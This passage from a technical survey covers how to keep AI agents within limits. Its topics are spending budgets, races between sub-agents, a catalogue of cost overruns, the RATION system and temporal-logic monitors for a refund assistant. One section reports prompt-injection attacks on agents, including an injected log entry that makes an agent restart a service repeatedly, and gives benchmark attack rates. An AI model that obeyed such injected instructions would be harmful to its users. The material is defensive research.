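Khan tested this kind of race with three sub-agents that started at the same time. Each made one call costing 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and they shared a limit of 60. Without a lock, all three passed the check before any recorded its cost, and they spent 69 units in all 30 runs. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, only one call fitted, and no run exceeded the limit. Two calls would have cost 46 units, so the high estimate again kept out a call that the budget could have covered. The model ran at a setting that makes its output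 nearly repeatable, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated 30 times. They show that this race can cause overspending, but not how often it does in practice.

If a programmer using Khan's Rust tool forgets to lock a budget shared between sub-agents, the code doesn't compile, because the tool represents a budget as a value that a program can't copy or use twice. Instead of sharing the budget, the programmer can split it. With a limit of 60, each of the three sub-agents got 20 units, and none could start because the reservation was 31. With a limit of 100, each got 33, and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

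One way for a parent agent to share its budget with sub-agents is to split it. In Ye and Tan's framework, an agent that delegates work gives each sub-agent an allocation, and the allocations can't add up to more than the parent's budget. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for unexpected costs, and whatever a sub-agent hasn't used when it finishes returns to a common pool. The other way is to charge each use of a resource to the acting agent, its parent and so on up the tree. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) does this in a runtime that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages processes.

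Under the second method, a parent with 100,000 tokens can give two sub-agents limits of 70,000 each. If the first uses 60,000, the second can use only 40,000, because the parent's total then reaches 100,000. This wastes less of the budget than fixed shares do, but one busy sub-agent can leave little for the others. AESP combines the two methods by reserving a sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also debiting every payment from the parent.

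Ye and Tan tested allocations on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence under a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. They report no violations, meaning that the allocations never added up to more than the budget, even in the run where one agent was allocated 40,000 tokens and used 56,000. Because the monitor checks after each call, several agents could overshoot in the same run and together use more than 100,000 tokens, even with valid allocations.

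### Retries and resets

Failed calls cost money too, so a budget for model calls has to count every attempt. Otherwise a loop of failing calls can run indefinitely. Ye and Tan retell a 2025 incident in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, which cost their owner $47,000.

Retries are harder to handle when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked. Suppose the gate reserves $300 for Ana's refund and the connection to the payment service times out. If the gate releases the reservation and the agent tries again, Ana may receive $600 while the counter shows $300. If the gate keeps the reservation, a second attempt would exceed the cap, so if the first payment failed, Ana gets nothing today.

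Agent libOS releases a reservation only when it has confirmed that the call never started. If the call may have gone through, it charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement. After a crash, it doesn't repeat such a call, but it can request a receipt from the provider if the developer has set this up. AESP also keeps the reservation once a signed transaction has left the gate, because the agent could still submit it. For Ana's refund, the shop could also attach a unique identifier to the payment and reuse it on every retry, so that a payment service that supports such identifiers pays only once.

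Counters also have to reset at the right moment. Obligation 4 sets a daily limit, so refunds of $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01 comply with it. The shop has to fix a time zone, and a refund that the gate reserves before midnight and settles afterwards should count towards the first day. Obligation 3 resets with every session, so a customer who opens a new chat can get three more refunds. Counters can also reset by accident. If the gate keeps its totals only in memory, restarting it gives every customer a new $500 allowance, and so does a policy change that creates new counters. PayPal's gateway avoids the problem with policy changes by computing each budget from existing usage records. As Sasidharan and colleagues explain, a budget that starts in the middle of a period includes what people have already spent in that period.

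### A catalogue of budget overruns

Khan also collected reports of agents that had spent more than their owners intended. He searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "cost", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 reports from 2023 to 2026. He counts 63 as confirmed incidents. The rest are mostly requests for budget features, or cases where maintainers acknowledged that such a feature was missing or broken. The largest loss to one user was about $2,150. Another user's coding agent spent $235 in four days.

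| Mechanism | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see or that the software miscounted | 22 |
| Growing context sent with every call | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate cost | 6 |

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed projects, but not how common they are, because Khan searched for failures. The categories are also uncertain. A second person who sorted the reports agreed with the first only moderately (Cohen's κ, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44). They agreed much more on whether a report described a bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment (κ = 0.84). The paper gives the number of candidates the search produced as 167 in one passage and about 950 in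 another. Still, a spending cap would limit the damage from every mechanism in the table, provided it counts all the costs and the counter works.

Ye and Tan measured how limits affect agents' work. Two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The token budget probably explains only part of the reduction in tokens, because the agents without it already averaged less than 50,000, and the limited agents also had fewer rounds and saw their remaining budget in the prompt. A few very long runs account for much of the higher average, and a hard limit would cut those runs short.

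### Limits from the request and from past runs

The shop chose its own limits of $500 and ten emails. A general-purpose assistant constantly gets new tasks, and nobody writes a budget for each one. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at the AI search company Perplexity with two universities, derives limits in two ways. A language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as "at most three emails" or "at most $200 per transfer". The system then uses past runs of similar tasks to add thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone else, and model tokens. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of those runs.

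The gate blocks any call that would break an explicit limit. If a call would exceed a threshold from past runs, the gate holds it and asks the agent to reconsider whether the task needs it. Each time, the gate also multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so a threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then 67.5. Because an agent that insists can eventually pass any threshold, these thresholds work more like checkpoints than budgets.

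RATION is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions for the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 38.7 percent of runs without a defence and in 16.5 percent with RATION. On the other three, the rate with RATION was at most 1.4 percent. Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time, and the table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

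| Controls in use | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 53.7 |
| Explicit rules for single actions | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| + explicit totals | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| + list of allowed tools | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| + thresholds from past runs | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the protection came from rules for single actions, such as one that fixes the recipient of an email. Totals helped considerably on AgentDyn and only slightly on the telecom tasks. The thresholds stopped further attacks only on AgentDyn, where the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 63.6 to 57.3 percent.

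### What a total leaves out

A total doesn't record order. If a session fits the budget, the same actions in any other order also fit, because the sum is the same and no partial sum exceeds it. A cap therefore can't distinguish `verify, read_order` from `read_order, verify`, so it can't enforce obligation 1, which is only about that order. It can't enforce obligation 5 either, because it limits how much the agent does but never requires it to do anything.

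A counter does not distinguish between actions that add the same amount to it. Under a limit on emails, a delivery update to a customer and a confidential order sent to a stranger each count as one. A budget also permits a single harmful action if it is small enough, so an agent that pays $500 to a fraudster on its first call still complies with obligation 4. Budgets work well when the harm comes from repetition. Du and colleagues give the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is legitimate, but together they keep the service offline.

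A budget could count risk instead of actions or money. More dangerous actions would get higher weights, and the gate would limit the sum. Du and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Weights help when actions differ in risk, provided the predicates can distinguish them. For example, sending an external email could weigh 40 and reading an order could weigh 1.

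A single severe action is harder to control with a budget. If its weight is above the limit, the gate always refuses it. If its weight is within the limit, an attacker can take the action first, while the budget is still full. Weights also make unrelated actions draw on the same budget. With a limit of 100 and the weights above, an agent that has read 61 orders can't send even one external email, although reading those orders may not have made the email more dangerous.

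Fixed weights can't capture the order in which actions occur. Under obligation 2, the agent may email the courier and then read a confidential order, but may not read the order and then email the courier. Let the email have weight *x* and the reading weight *y*. The gate must allow the first sequence, so *x* + *y* must be within the limit. The second sequence has the same sum, so the gate allows it too, whatever the values of *x* and *y*.

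RATION tracks each quantity separately instead of combining them into one score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it would need extensions to handle rules relating several tools, or risks that don't simply add up. One such extension is to let a weight depend on what has already happened. For example, an external email could weigh 1 at first and 1,000 after the agent has read a confidential order. This enforces obligation 2, but the gate now has to record whether the agent has read such an order, which is what the two-state monitor described earlier does. Any weight above the limit would produce the same decisions as 1,000.

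## Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) can express obligation 2 without mentioning states or weights. The formula is `G(confidential → ¬F external)`, which means that whenever an action reads a confidential order, no external email follows. LTLf has the same syntax as linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs. LTL describes infinite sequences, and some of its formulas have a different meaning on finite ones.

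### Grammar and truth conditions

The simplest formulas are predicates, such as `refund` for "this action is a refund". Larger formulas combine them with "not", "and", "next" (X) and "until" (U):

φ ::= *a* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula is true at a position of a trace. The table numbers the positions from 1 to *n*.

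| Formula | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| *a* | the predicate *a* is true of action *i* |
| ¬φ | φ is false at *i* |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at *i* |
| X φ | *i* < *n*, and φ is true at *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n*, and φ is true at every *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j* |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) have their usual meanings, and the other operators are abbreviations.

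| Abbreviation | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F φ | true U φ | φ is true now or later |
| G φ | ¬F ¬φ | φ is true now and at every later position |
| N φ | ¬X ¬φ | if there is a next position, φ is true there |
| φ W ψ | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ is true until ψ is, or to the end if ψ never is |

The operators X (strong next) and N (weak next) differ only at the last position of a trace, where X φ is false and N φ is true for every φ. Suppose the shop wants a confirmation immediately after each refund. If a session's only refund is its last action, `G(refund → X confirm)` is false, but `G(refund → N confirm)` is true because N doesn't require a next action to exist.

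The symbols vary between authors. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) writes the weak next as X with a subscript w. In *AgentLTL*, a rule language for agents' tool calls, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) mention the same symbol as a notation for the strong next. A developer who copies a formula from one system to another should check the formula's value at the last position.

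### How finite traces change meanings

On an infinite trace, `G F checkpoint` ("always eventually a checkpoint") requires infinitely many checkpoints. On a finite trace, it only requires the last action to be a checkpoint. At the last position, `F checkpoint` is true only if the last action is a checkpoint, and if it is, `F checkpoint` is also true at every earlier position. De Giacomo and Vardi show that `F G checkpoint` ("eventually always a checkpoint") reduces to the same condition on finite traces, although the two formulas differ on infinite traces.

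On a finite trace, `G F checkpoint` holds only if the last action is `checkpoint`. The last action of a properly closed session is `end`, so no such session would satisfy the formula if the shop used it to require regular saves. "Always" and "eventually" are still useful together when an implication separates them, as in `G(refund → F confirm)`.

The strong next can also make a formula impossible to satisfy. On infinite traces, `G X a` means that *a* is true at every position after the first. On finite traces, the formula is always false, because `X a` is false at the last position. `G N a` expresses the intended rule.

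Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested whether people notice such differences. One question asked whether ¬X *a* and X ¬*a* are equivalent, as they are in LTL but not in LTLf. Students who had just attended a lecture on LTLf got about 7 percent of these equivalence questions wrong, while respondents from a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 21 percent wrong. This doesn't show that the researchers understood the logic less well, because the groups answered different selections of questions and the researchers received no introduction to the semantics.

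### Obligations 1, 2 and 5 as formulas

The formulas below use `read` for reading any order, `confidential` for reading a confidential one, and `external` for sending an email outside the company.

| Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Verify before reading | `¬read W verify` |
| 2. No external email after a confidential record | `G(confidential → ¬F external)` |
| 5. Confirm every refund | `G(refund → F confirm)` |

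The formula for obligation 5 is easiest to evaluate by hand from the last position backwards. `F confirm` is true at a position if the action there is a confirmation or if `F confirm` is true at the next position. The whole formula is true at a position if `refund → F confirm` is true there and, unless it is the last position, the whole formula is also true at the next position.

| Position | Action | `F confirm` | `refund → F confirm` | `G(refund → F confirm)` |
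|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | `end` | false | true | true |
| 5 | `refund` | false | false | false |
| 4 | `confirm` | true | true | false |
| 3 | `refund` | true | true | false |
| 2 | `approve` | true | true | false |
| 1 | `verify` | true | true | false |

The formula is false at position 1, so the trace violates obligation 5. A confirmation follows the first refund but not the second. Adding a `confirm` between the second refund and `end` would make every entry in the last column true. A single confirmation after both refunds would also satisfy the formula, which therefore expresses the simple reading of the obligation.

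F includes the current position, which matters if two predicates can be true of the same action. Suppose the shop adds a tool that reads a confidential order and emails it to an outside address in one call. The formula for obligation 2 forbids that call, although the English rule covers only emails sent after the reading.

### Strong until and weak until

A common mistake is to translate obligation 1, "no reading until the customer is verified", directly as `¬read U verify`. The U operator also requires that verification eventually happens.

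Suppose a customer asks for the shop's opening hours. The agent emails the answer and closes the session, so the trace is `send_email, end`. The agent has not read an order, but `¬read U verify` is false because `verify` never occurs. A gate enforcing this formula would allow the email, since `verify` could still follow, but it would refuse `end` until the customer had proved their identity, which a question about opening hours should not require.

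The weak version, `¬read W verify`, is true of this trace because the agent never reads an order. It is still false of `read_order, verify`, so it forbids exactly what obligation 1 forbids.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of errors in LTL, lists the confusion of U with W as one of them. Greenman and colleagues found only a few cases in their later surveys, but one came from the symposium group. Overall, the students got 21 percent of their LTL and LTLf formulas wrong in one year and 25 percent in the next, and the symposium group got 34 percent wrong.

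A ready-made predicate can have the same problem. In AgentLTL, `Before(verify, read_order)` is false if either tool is never called. This suits Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, where each task has a reference run that contains the required calls. If the shop used this predicate as a rule, it would also reject a session in which the agent verifies a customer and then has no order to read.

### DECLARE patterns

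Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by using patterns with known formulas. DECLARE is a language of such patterns for business processes. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) describe it as "open" in *Declarative Process Specifications*, because it permits everything that no constraint forbids. A flowchart permits only the paths it shows. An open description suits an agent that can complete a task in many acceptable ways.

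Their main example is university admissions. An applicant must create an account before registering for a selection round, and each registration must lead to an evaluation before the applicant can register again. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses a ticket-booking process in which the customer pays at most once, the ticket must follow the payment, and the same booking cannot include both a ticket and a cancellation.

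The patterns below are useful for the refund assistant.

| Pattern | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | `¬b W a` | obligation 1, with *a* = `verify` and *b* = `read` |
| Not succession | `G(a → ¬F b)` | obligation 2, with *a* = `confidential` and *b* = `external` |
| Response | `G(a → F b)` | obligation 5, with *a* = `refund` and *b* = `confirm` |
| Alternate response | `G(a → X(¬a U b))` | confirm each refund before making another |
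| Absence 4 | `¬F(a ∧ X F(a ∧ X F(a ∧ X F a)))` | obligation 3, with *a* = `refund` |

The number in an absence pattern is the first forbidden count, so "absence 4" permits at most three refunds. Alternate response is stricter than a rule that each refund needs its own confirmation. It rejects `refund, refund, confirm, confirm`, which has as many confirmations as refunds.

*Time to Reason* (2026), which uses DECLARE rules in machine learning, describes the chain precedence pattern as requiring every *b* to come immediately after an *a*. Its formula, `G(X b → a)`, checks every *b* except one at position 1, because X refers only to later positions. The formula therefore accepts the trace `b, c, a`, which Di Ciccio and Montali list as a violation of the pattern. If the shop used this formula to require an approval immediately before each refund, a session could begin with an unapproved refund.

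### Past-time operators

A formula that looks backwards from each *b* can close this gap. Past-time operators mirror the ones above.

| Formula | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| Y φ ("yesterday") | *i* > 1, and φ is true at *i* − 1 |
| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ is true at some *j* ≤ *i*, and φ is true at every *k* with *j* < *k* ≤ *i* |
| O φ ("once") | φ is true at *i* or at some earlier position |
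| H φ ("historically") | φ is true at *i* and at every earlier position |

The corrected pattern is `G(b → Y a)`, which is false if *b* comes first because Y *a* is false at position 1. The weak version of yesterday, which *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) writes as Z, makes Z *a* true at position 1, so `G(b → Z a)` would still allow *b* to come first, as the original formula does.

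Many rules for agents are permissions, which allow an action only if the past meets some condition. Past-time operators express these directly. Obligation 1 becomes `G(read → O verify)`, which means that whenever the agent reads an order, it must already have verified a customer. This version doesn't use until, so the rule's author can't choose the wrong form of it. Obligation 2 becomes `G(external → ¬O confidential)`. In both formulas, the condition after the arrow depends only on the pending action and earlier ones, so the gate can check it when the agent proposes the action.

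"Since" can express permissions that expire. If customers could log out, `G(read → (¬logout S verify))` would permit a read only if the agent has verified a customer and no logout has occurred since.

Obligation 5 can also be written as a permission that restricts `end` instead of requiring `confirm`. The formula is `G(end → ¬(¬confirm S refund))`. The subformula `¬confirm S refund` is true if there has been a refund with no confirmation since, and the rule forbids closing the session then. The two versions differ if the connection drops after a refund but before the confirmation. That trace violates `G(refund → F confirm)` but satisfies the version about `end`, because it contains no `end`.

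Past-time operators make some rules easier to write, but they don't add expressive power. Pure-past logic uses only these operators and evaluates a formula at the last position of the trace. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) explains that pure-past logic can define exactly the same sets of traces as LTLf, although translating a formula in either direction can make it exponentially longer. The choice of logic also affects how much computation it takes to build an automaton from the formula.

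Without past-time operators, obligation 1 needs some form of until. Cohen, Perrin and Pin prove in *On the expressive power of temporal logic* that formulas using only "next" and "eventually" can't express `a U b` if there is a third kind of action besides *a* and *b*. Their argument also applies to obligation 1, whose automaton has the same transitions as the one in their example.

### Numbers, clocks and data

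LTLf can limit how many times an action occurs, but only by listing the occurrences. "At most *n* refunds" means that *n* + 1 refunds never occur, so the formula needs *n* + 1 nested eventualities. The formula for obligation 3 has four, and a limit of 20 order readings would need 21. AgentLTL provides a predicate that compares the number of calls with a given limit. This makes the rule short, but the counting happens outside the temporal operators.

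Sums are much harder to express because LTLf has no arithmetic. For a single customer and a single day, a formula for the $500 cap exists in principle, since the automaton for it is finite and its total never goes down. But the formula would have to encode every way that refunds can add up to more than $500. In practice, the gate should keep the total and provide a predicate such as "this refund fits within the cap".

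LTLf has no clock either. The operator X refers to the next action, whether it comes a second later or the next day. AgentLTL's `WithinSteps` predicate limits the number of calls between two actions, not the time between them. LTLf therefore can't express obligation 6 by itself.

For a known order, such as 17, obligation 7 is the formula `G(refund_17 → O approve_17)`. A fixed list of orders needs one such formula per order. An LTLf formula has a finite number of predicates, so it can't cover order numbers that are unknown when the formula is written. First-order extensions of the logic add variables for this purpose.

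De Giacomo and Vardi point out a different kind of limit. An LTLf formula describes the actions in a trace, not the actions that the agent could have taken instead. It can require that a refund happens only after an approval, but it can't require that a refund is possible after one. The eight obligations therefore wouldn't reveal a faulty gate that refused every refund, because its traces would still satisfy all of them.

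### Why LTLf cannot state obligation 8

No LTLf formula can express obligation 8, even though it needs no arithmetic on amounts, clock or data values and an automaton with ten live states can check it.

Ordinary regular expressions describe sequences using choice, concatenation and the star, which means "repeat any number of times". Star-free expressions replace the star with complement, which means "every sequence except these". For example, "no refund anywhere" is the complement of "anything, then a refund, then anything", and "anything" needs no star because it is the complement of the empty set. De Giacomo and Vardi recall the classical result that LTLf defines exactly the sets of traces that star-free expressions describe.

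Cohen and colleagues prove an equivalent condition that shows what LTLf can't express. For every LTLf formula there is a number *m* such that, once a string of actions occurs at least *m* times in a row, one more repetition can't change whether the trace satisfies the formula. An LTLf formula can therefore distinguish two refunds from three, but beyond *m* repetitions it can't distinguish an even number from an odd one.

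Suppose a formula did express obligation 8. Choose a multiple of ten that is at least *m*, such as 100 if *m* is 94, and compare two traces:

- 100 checkpoints followed by nine order readings. The readings are at positions 101 to 109, so the trace complies.
- 101 checkpoints followed by nine order readings. The readings are at positions 102 to 110, so the trace violates the rule at position 110.

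The traces differ only by one extra repetition of `checkpoint`, so the formula must be true on both or false on both. Obligation 8 holds on only one of them, so the formula doesn't express it. The same argument works for any *m*. Leucker and Sánchez, in *Regular Linear Temporal Logic*, cite an earlier version of this result, Pierre Wolper's proof that LTL can't express "*p* holds at every other moment".

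A formula that requires a checkpoint at position 10 and another exactly ten actions after every checkpoint is too strict. An optional checkpoint at position 13 would also require checkpoints at positions 23, 33 and so on.

If checkpoints may occur only at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on, the rule becomes expressible. With *c* for `checkpoint` and N⁹ for nine weak nexts in a row, the formula is:

`(¬c ∧ N¬c ∧ … ∧ N⁸¬c ∧ N⁹c) ∧ G(c → (N¬c ∧ … ∧ N⁹¬c ∧ N¹⁰c))`

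The first part puts the first checkpoint at position 10. The second part requires nine other actions after each checkpoint and then another checkpoint, unless the session ends first. The formula doesn't need to track the position, because the last checkpoint marks where the current group of ten began. A long run of checkpoints, which the proof above relies on, violates this rule at its first checkpoint.

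The same distinction explains why two of the papers appear to disagree. De Giacomo and Vardi list alternating sequences among the properties that LTLf can't express, while Cohen and colleagues give a formula for sequences of the form *abab…ab*. De Giacomo and Vardi allow the two alternating conditions to overlap. If the first condition is "any action" and the second is "a checkpoint", a checkpoint can occur at any position, so it doesn't show whether that position is odd or even. In Cohen and colleagues' example, *a* and *b* are different letters, so the letter at each position shows whether the position is odd or even.

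To keep using LTLf, a team can move the counting into the labelling. If the gate counts actions and provides a predicate `tenth` that is true at every tenth position, obligation 8 can be written as `G(tenth → checkpoint)`.

### LDLf: adding regular expressions

De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which can express obligation 8 without this extra predicate. It adds two operators that contain a regular expression ρ, whose basic symbols are tests on single actions:

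- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a position if some sequence of actions starting there matches ρ and leads to a position where φ is true.
- [ρ]φ is true if φ is true at every position that such a sequence leads to.

For example, `F confirm` becomes ⟨true\*⟩`confirm`, because true\* matches any number of actions of any kind. With true⁹ for nine actions of any kind, obligation 8 becomes:

[(true¹⁰)\* ; true⁹] `checkpoint`

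The semicolon means "followed by". The expression matches sequences of 9 actions, 19 actions, 29 actions and so on, which lead from position 1 to positions 10, 20, 30 and so on. The formula requires a checkpoint at each of these positions that the session reaches. It doesn't restrict other positions, so the assistant may make checkpoints there too.

LDLf can describe exactly the regular sets of traces, which are the rules that a finite automaton can check, so it still can't express rules that depend on unlimited sums or unlimited order numbers.

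The additional expressive power doesn't raise the worst-case complexity of checking whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning whether any trace makes it true. A developer can use this check to find rules that contradict each other. For example, if the shop added an anonymous chat in which the agent must never verify anyone, `¬read U verify` and `G ¬verify` couldn't both be true. They could both be true if the first formula used the weak until instead.

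Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf. An algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, but the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Regular expressions with complement also make negation easy to express, but checking whether such an expression matches any string is far harder, and no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time it can take.

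Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that the original method for turning LDLf formulas into automata can loop forever when a star applies to an expression that can match zero actions, as in *p*\*\*. The formula for obligation 8 avoids this problem because each repetition inside its star matches exactly ten actions. Smith and Vardi fix the problem by replacing the regular expressions with small automata, and they also add past-time operators. Satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete for the resulting logic, and their method works for every LDLf formula once its regular expressions are converted to automata.

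## Turning a formula into a running monitor

An LTLf formula is true or false on a complete trace, but a gate must allow or refuse each action while the session is still running. After `approve, refund`, the formula for obligation 5 is false but can still become true. After an initial `read_order`, the formula for obligation 1 is false and can no longer become true. A monitor that only evaluated each formula on the trace so far would return "false" in both cases. A gate that refused every action with this result would block all refunds, because the formula for obligation 5 is always false immediately after a refund.

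### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

A more useful monitor returns one of four verdicts, depending on whether the trace so far satisfies the formula and whether any continuation could change that answer.

| Verdict | The trace so far | Its continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | satisfies the formula | all satisfy it |
| Currently satisfied | satisfies the formula | at least one violates it |
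| Currently violated | violates the formula | at least one satisfies it |
| Permanently violated | violates the formula | all violate it |

Every trace has exactly one of these verdicts. A trace is permanently violated exactly when it is a bad prefix. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) that a safety property is never currently violated, because any violation is already permanent.

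The next table follows one session under `¬read W verify` (obligation 1) and `G(refund → F confirm)` (obligation 5).

| Action | Obligation 1 | Obligation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `verify` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `read_order` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `approve` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
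| `refund` | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| `confirm` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `end` | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied |

If the session had started with `read_order`, obligation 1 would have become permanently violated. The mistaken translation `¬read U verify` is currently violated after the first email, so a developer can spot the error by checking the verdicts in a test.

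The last verdict for obligation 5 is permanent only because nothing can follow `end`. The formula doesn't express this, so a monitor that allows every continuation would treat `refund, end, confirm` as possible and report `refund, end` as only currently violated. The developer can add the rule `G(end → N false)`, which forbids any action after `end`. Alternatively, the harness can signal that the trace is complete, which makes the current verdict permanent. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* uses such a signal.

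Xiao and colleagues apply the four verdicts to contracts for agents. A contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption could be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised limit. The contract fails if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not. If the assumption is permanently violated, the contract becomes idle, so a faulty policy service doesn't count as a violation by the agent. The gate blocks the action in both cases.

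### Conflicts between rules

Two rules can become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied alone. In the ticket-booking process described earlier, a ticket must follow the payment, and a booking can't include both a ticket and a cancellation. If the customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels, the first rule still requires a ticket, but the second no longer allows one.

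| Action | A ticket follows payment | No ticket with a cancellation | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| accept the terms | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| cancel | currently violated | currently satisfied | permanently violated |

After the cancellation, the first rule still requires a ticket and the second forbids one. Separate monitors for each rule report nothing new at this point, so a gate that uses only these would allow the cancellation. A monitor has to check the conjunction of the rules to detect the conflict immediately.

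This problem can't occur if all the rules are safety properties. When every continuation of a trace breaks some rule, the trace itself already breaks one, and that rule's own monitor reports a permanent violation. So small monitors running side by side are enough for seven of the eight obligations. Only obligation 5, the response obligation, could conflict with another rule in this way.

### Compiling the formula to a coloured automaton

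The most common implementation compiles the formula to a deterministic finite automaton before any session starts. A state is final if the trace that leads to it satisfies the formula. The compiler then gives each state a verdict, or "colour", by checking which states are reachable from it.

| The state is | States reachable from it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| final | only final ones | permanently satisfied |
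| final | at least one non-final | currently satisfied |
| not final | at least one final | currently violated |
| not final | only non-final ones | permanently violated |

For obligation 1, this produces the automaton from the section on finite-state monitors. The formula is currently satisfied in state U, because U is final but can lead to the sink. It is permanently satisfied in state V, because V leads only to itself, and permanently violated in the sink. For obligation 5, the formula is currently satisfied in state "clear" and currently violated in state "owing".

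The compilation can be very expensive. It has two steps, and each can increase the size exponentially.

1. The compiler builds a nondeterministic automaton, in which one action can lead from a state to several next states. Each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A formula with *n* subformulas has up to 2^*n* such sets. The automaton is nondeterministic because a formula can offer alternatives. For example, `a U b` is true if *b* is true now, or if *a* is true now and `a U b` is true at the next action.
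2. A monitor can't know in advance which alternative will succeed, so the deterministic automaton tracks all of them at once. Each of its states is a set of states from the first automaton, so there can be up to 2^(2^*n*).

With five subformulas, the first bound is 32 states and the second is about 4.3 billion. For some LTLf formulas, the size of even the smallest deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a better compiler can't always avoid this growth.

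Most practical rules produce automata far smaller than the worst case. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* notes that after minimisation, which merges equivalent states, the deterministic automaton is often no larger than the nondeterministic one. DECLARE patterns have small automata that a developer can prepare in advance. To monitor a conjunction of patterns, the software combines their automata one at a time and minimises the result after each step.

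With this method, a laptop compiled a real clinical guideline with 13 constraints in 0.58 seconds, producing an automaton with 49 states and 1,029 transitions. A larger model, made by repeating the guideline until it had 30 constraints, took about 18 minutes and had roughly 250,000 states and transitions in total. The software listed every transition separately, and newer tools store them more compactly. Still, compiling a moderately long list of rules as one formula can be slow.

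Once the automaton exists, checking each action takes only one transition. The monitor can also use the automaton for the conjunction to list every action that would now lead to a permanent violation. A gate could give an agent this list after a refusal, so the agent doesn't have to find the permitted actions by trial and error.

### Rewriting the formula after each action

Progression avoids the compilation by rewriting the formula after each action into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011) describes this as splitting a formula into a requirement on the current observation and an obligation for the future. The technique has also been used in automated planning.

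On finite traces, the result depends on whether the session continues. In the table, φ′ is φ rewritten for the current action.

| Formula | If the session continues | If this action is the last |
|---|---|---|
| a predicate | true or false | true or false |
| X φ | φ | false |
| N φ | φ | true |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ | φ′ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ | φ′ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ′ |

The monitor rewrites each part of an "and" or "or" separately. It first transforms the formula so that negation applies only to predicates.

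Suppose the agent takes the actions `refund`, `send_email` and `confirm` under obligation 5. At `refund`, the monitor rewrites the inner formula `refund → F confirm`. The predicate `refund` is true, and `F confirm` becomes `false ∨ F confirm`, which simplifies to `F confirm`. The rule for G then adds the original formula, because the obligation also applies to later refunds.

| Action | Value if the session stopped here | Formula for the rest of the trace | Verdict |
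|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | false | `F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)` | currently violated |
| `send_email` | false | `F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)` | currently violated |
| `confirm` | true | `G(refund → F confirm)` | currently satisfied |

The email leaves the formula unchanged. The confirmation makes `F confirm` true, so only the original formula remains. These two formulas correspond to the states "owing" and "clear" in the automaton. Progression therefore builds an automaton's states as the session reaches them, rather than all in advance.

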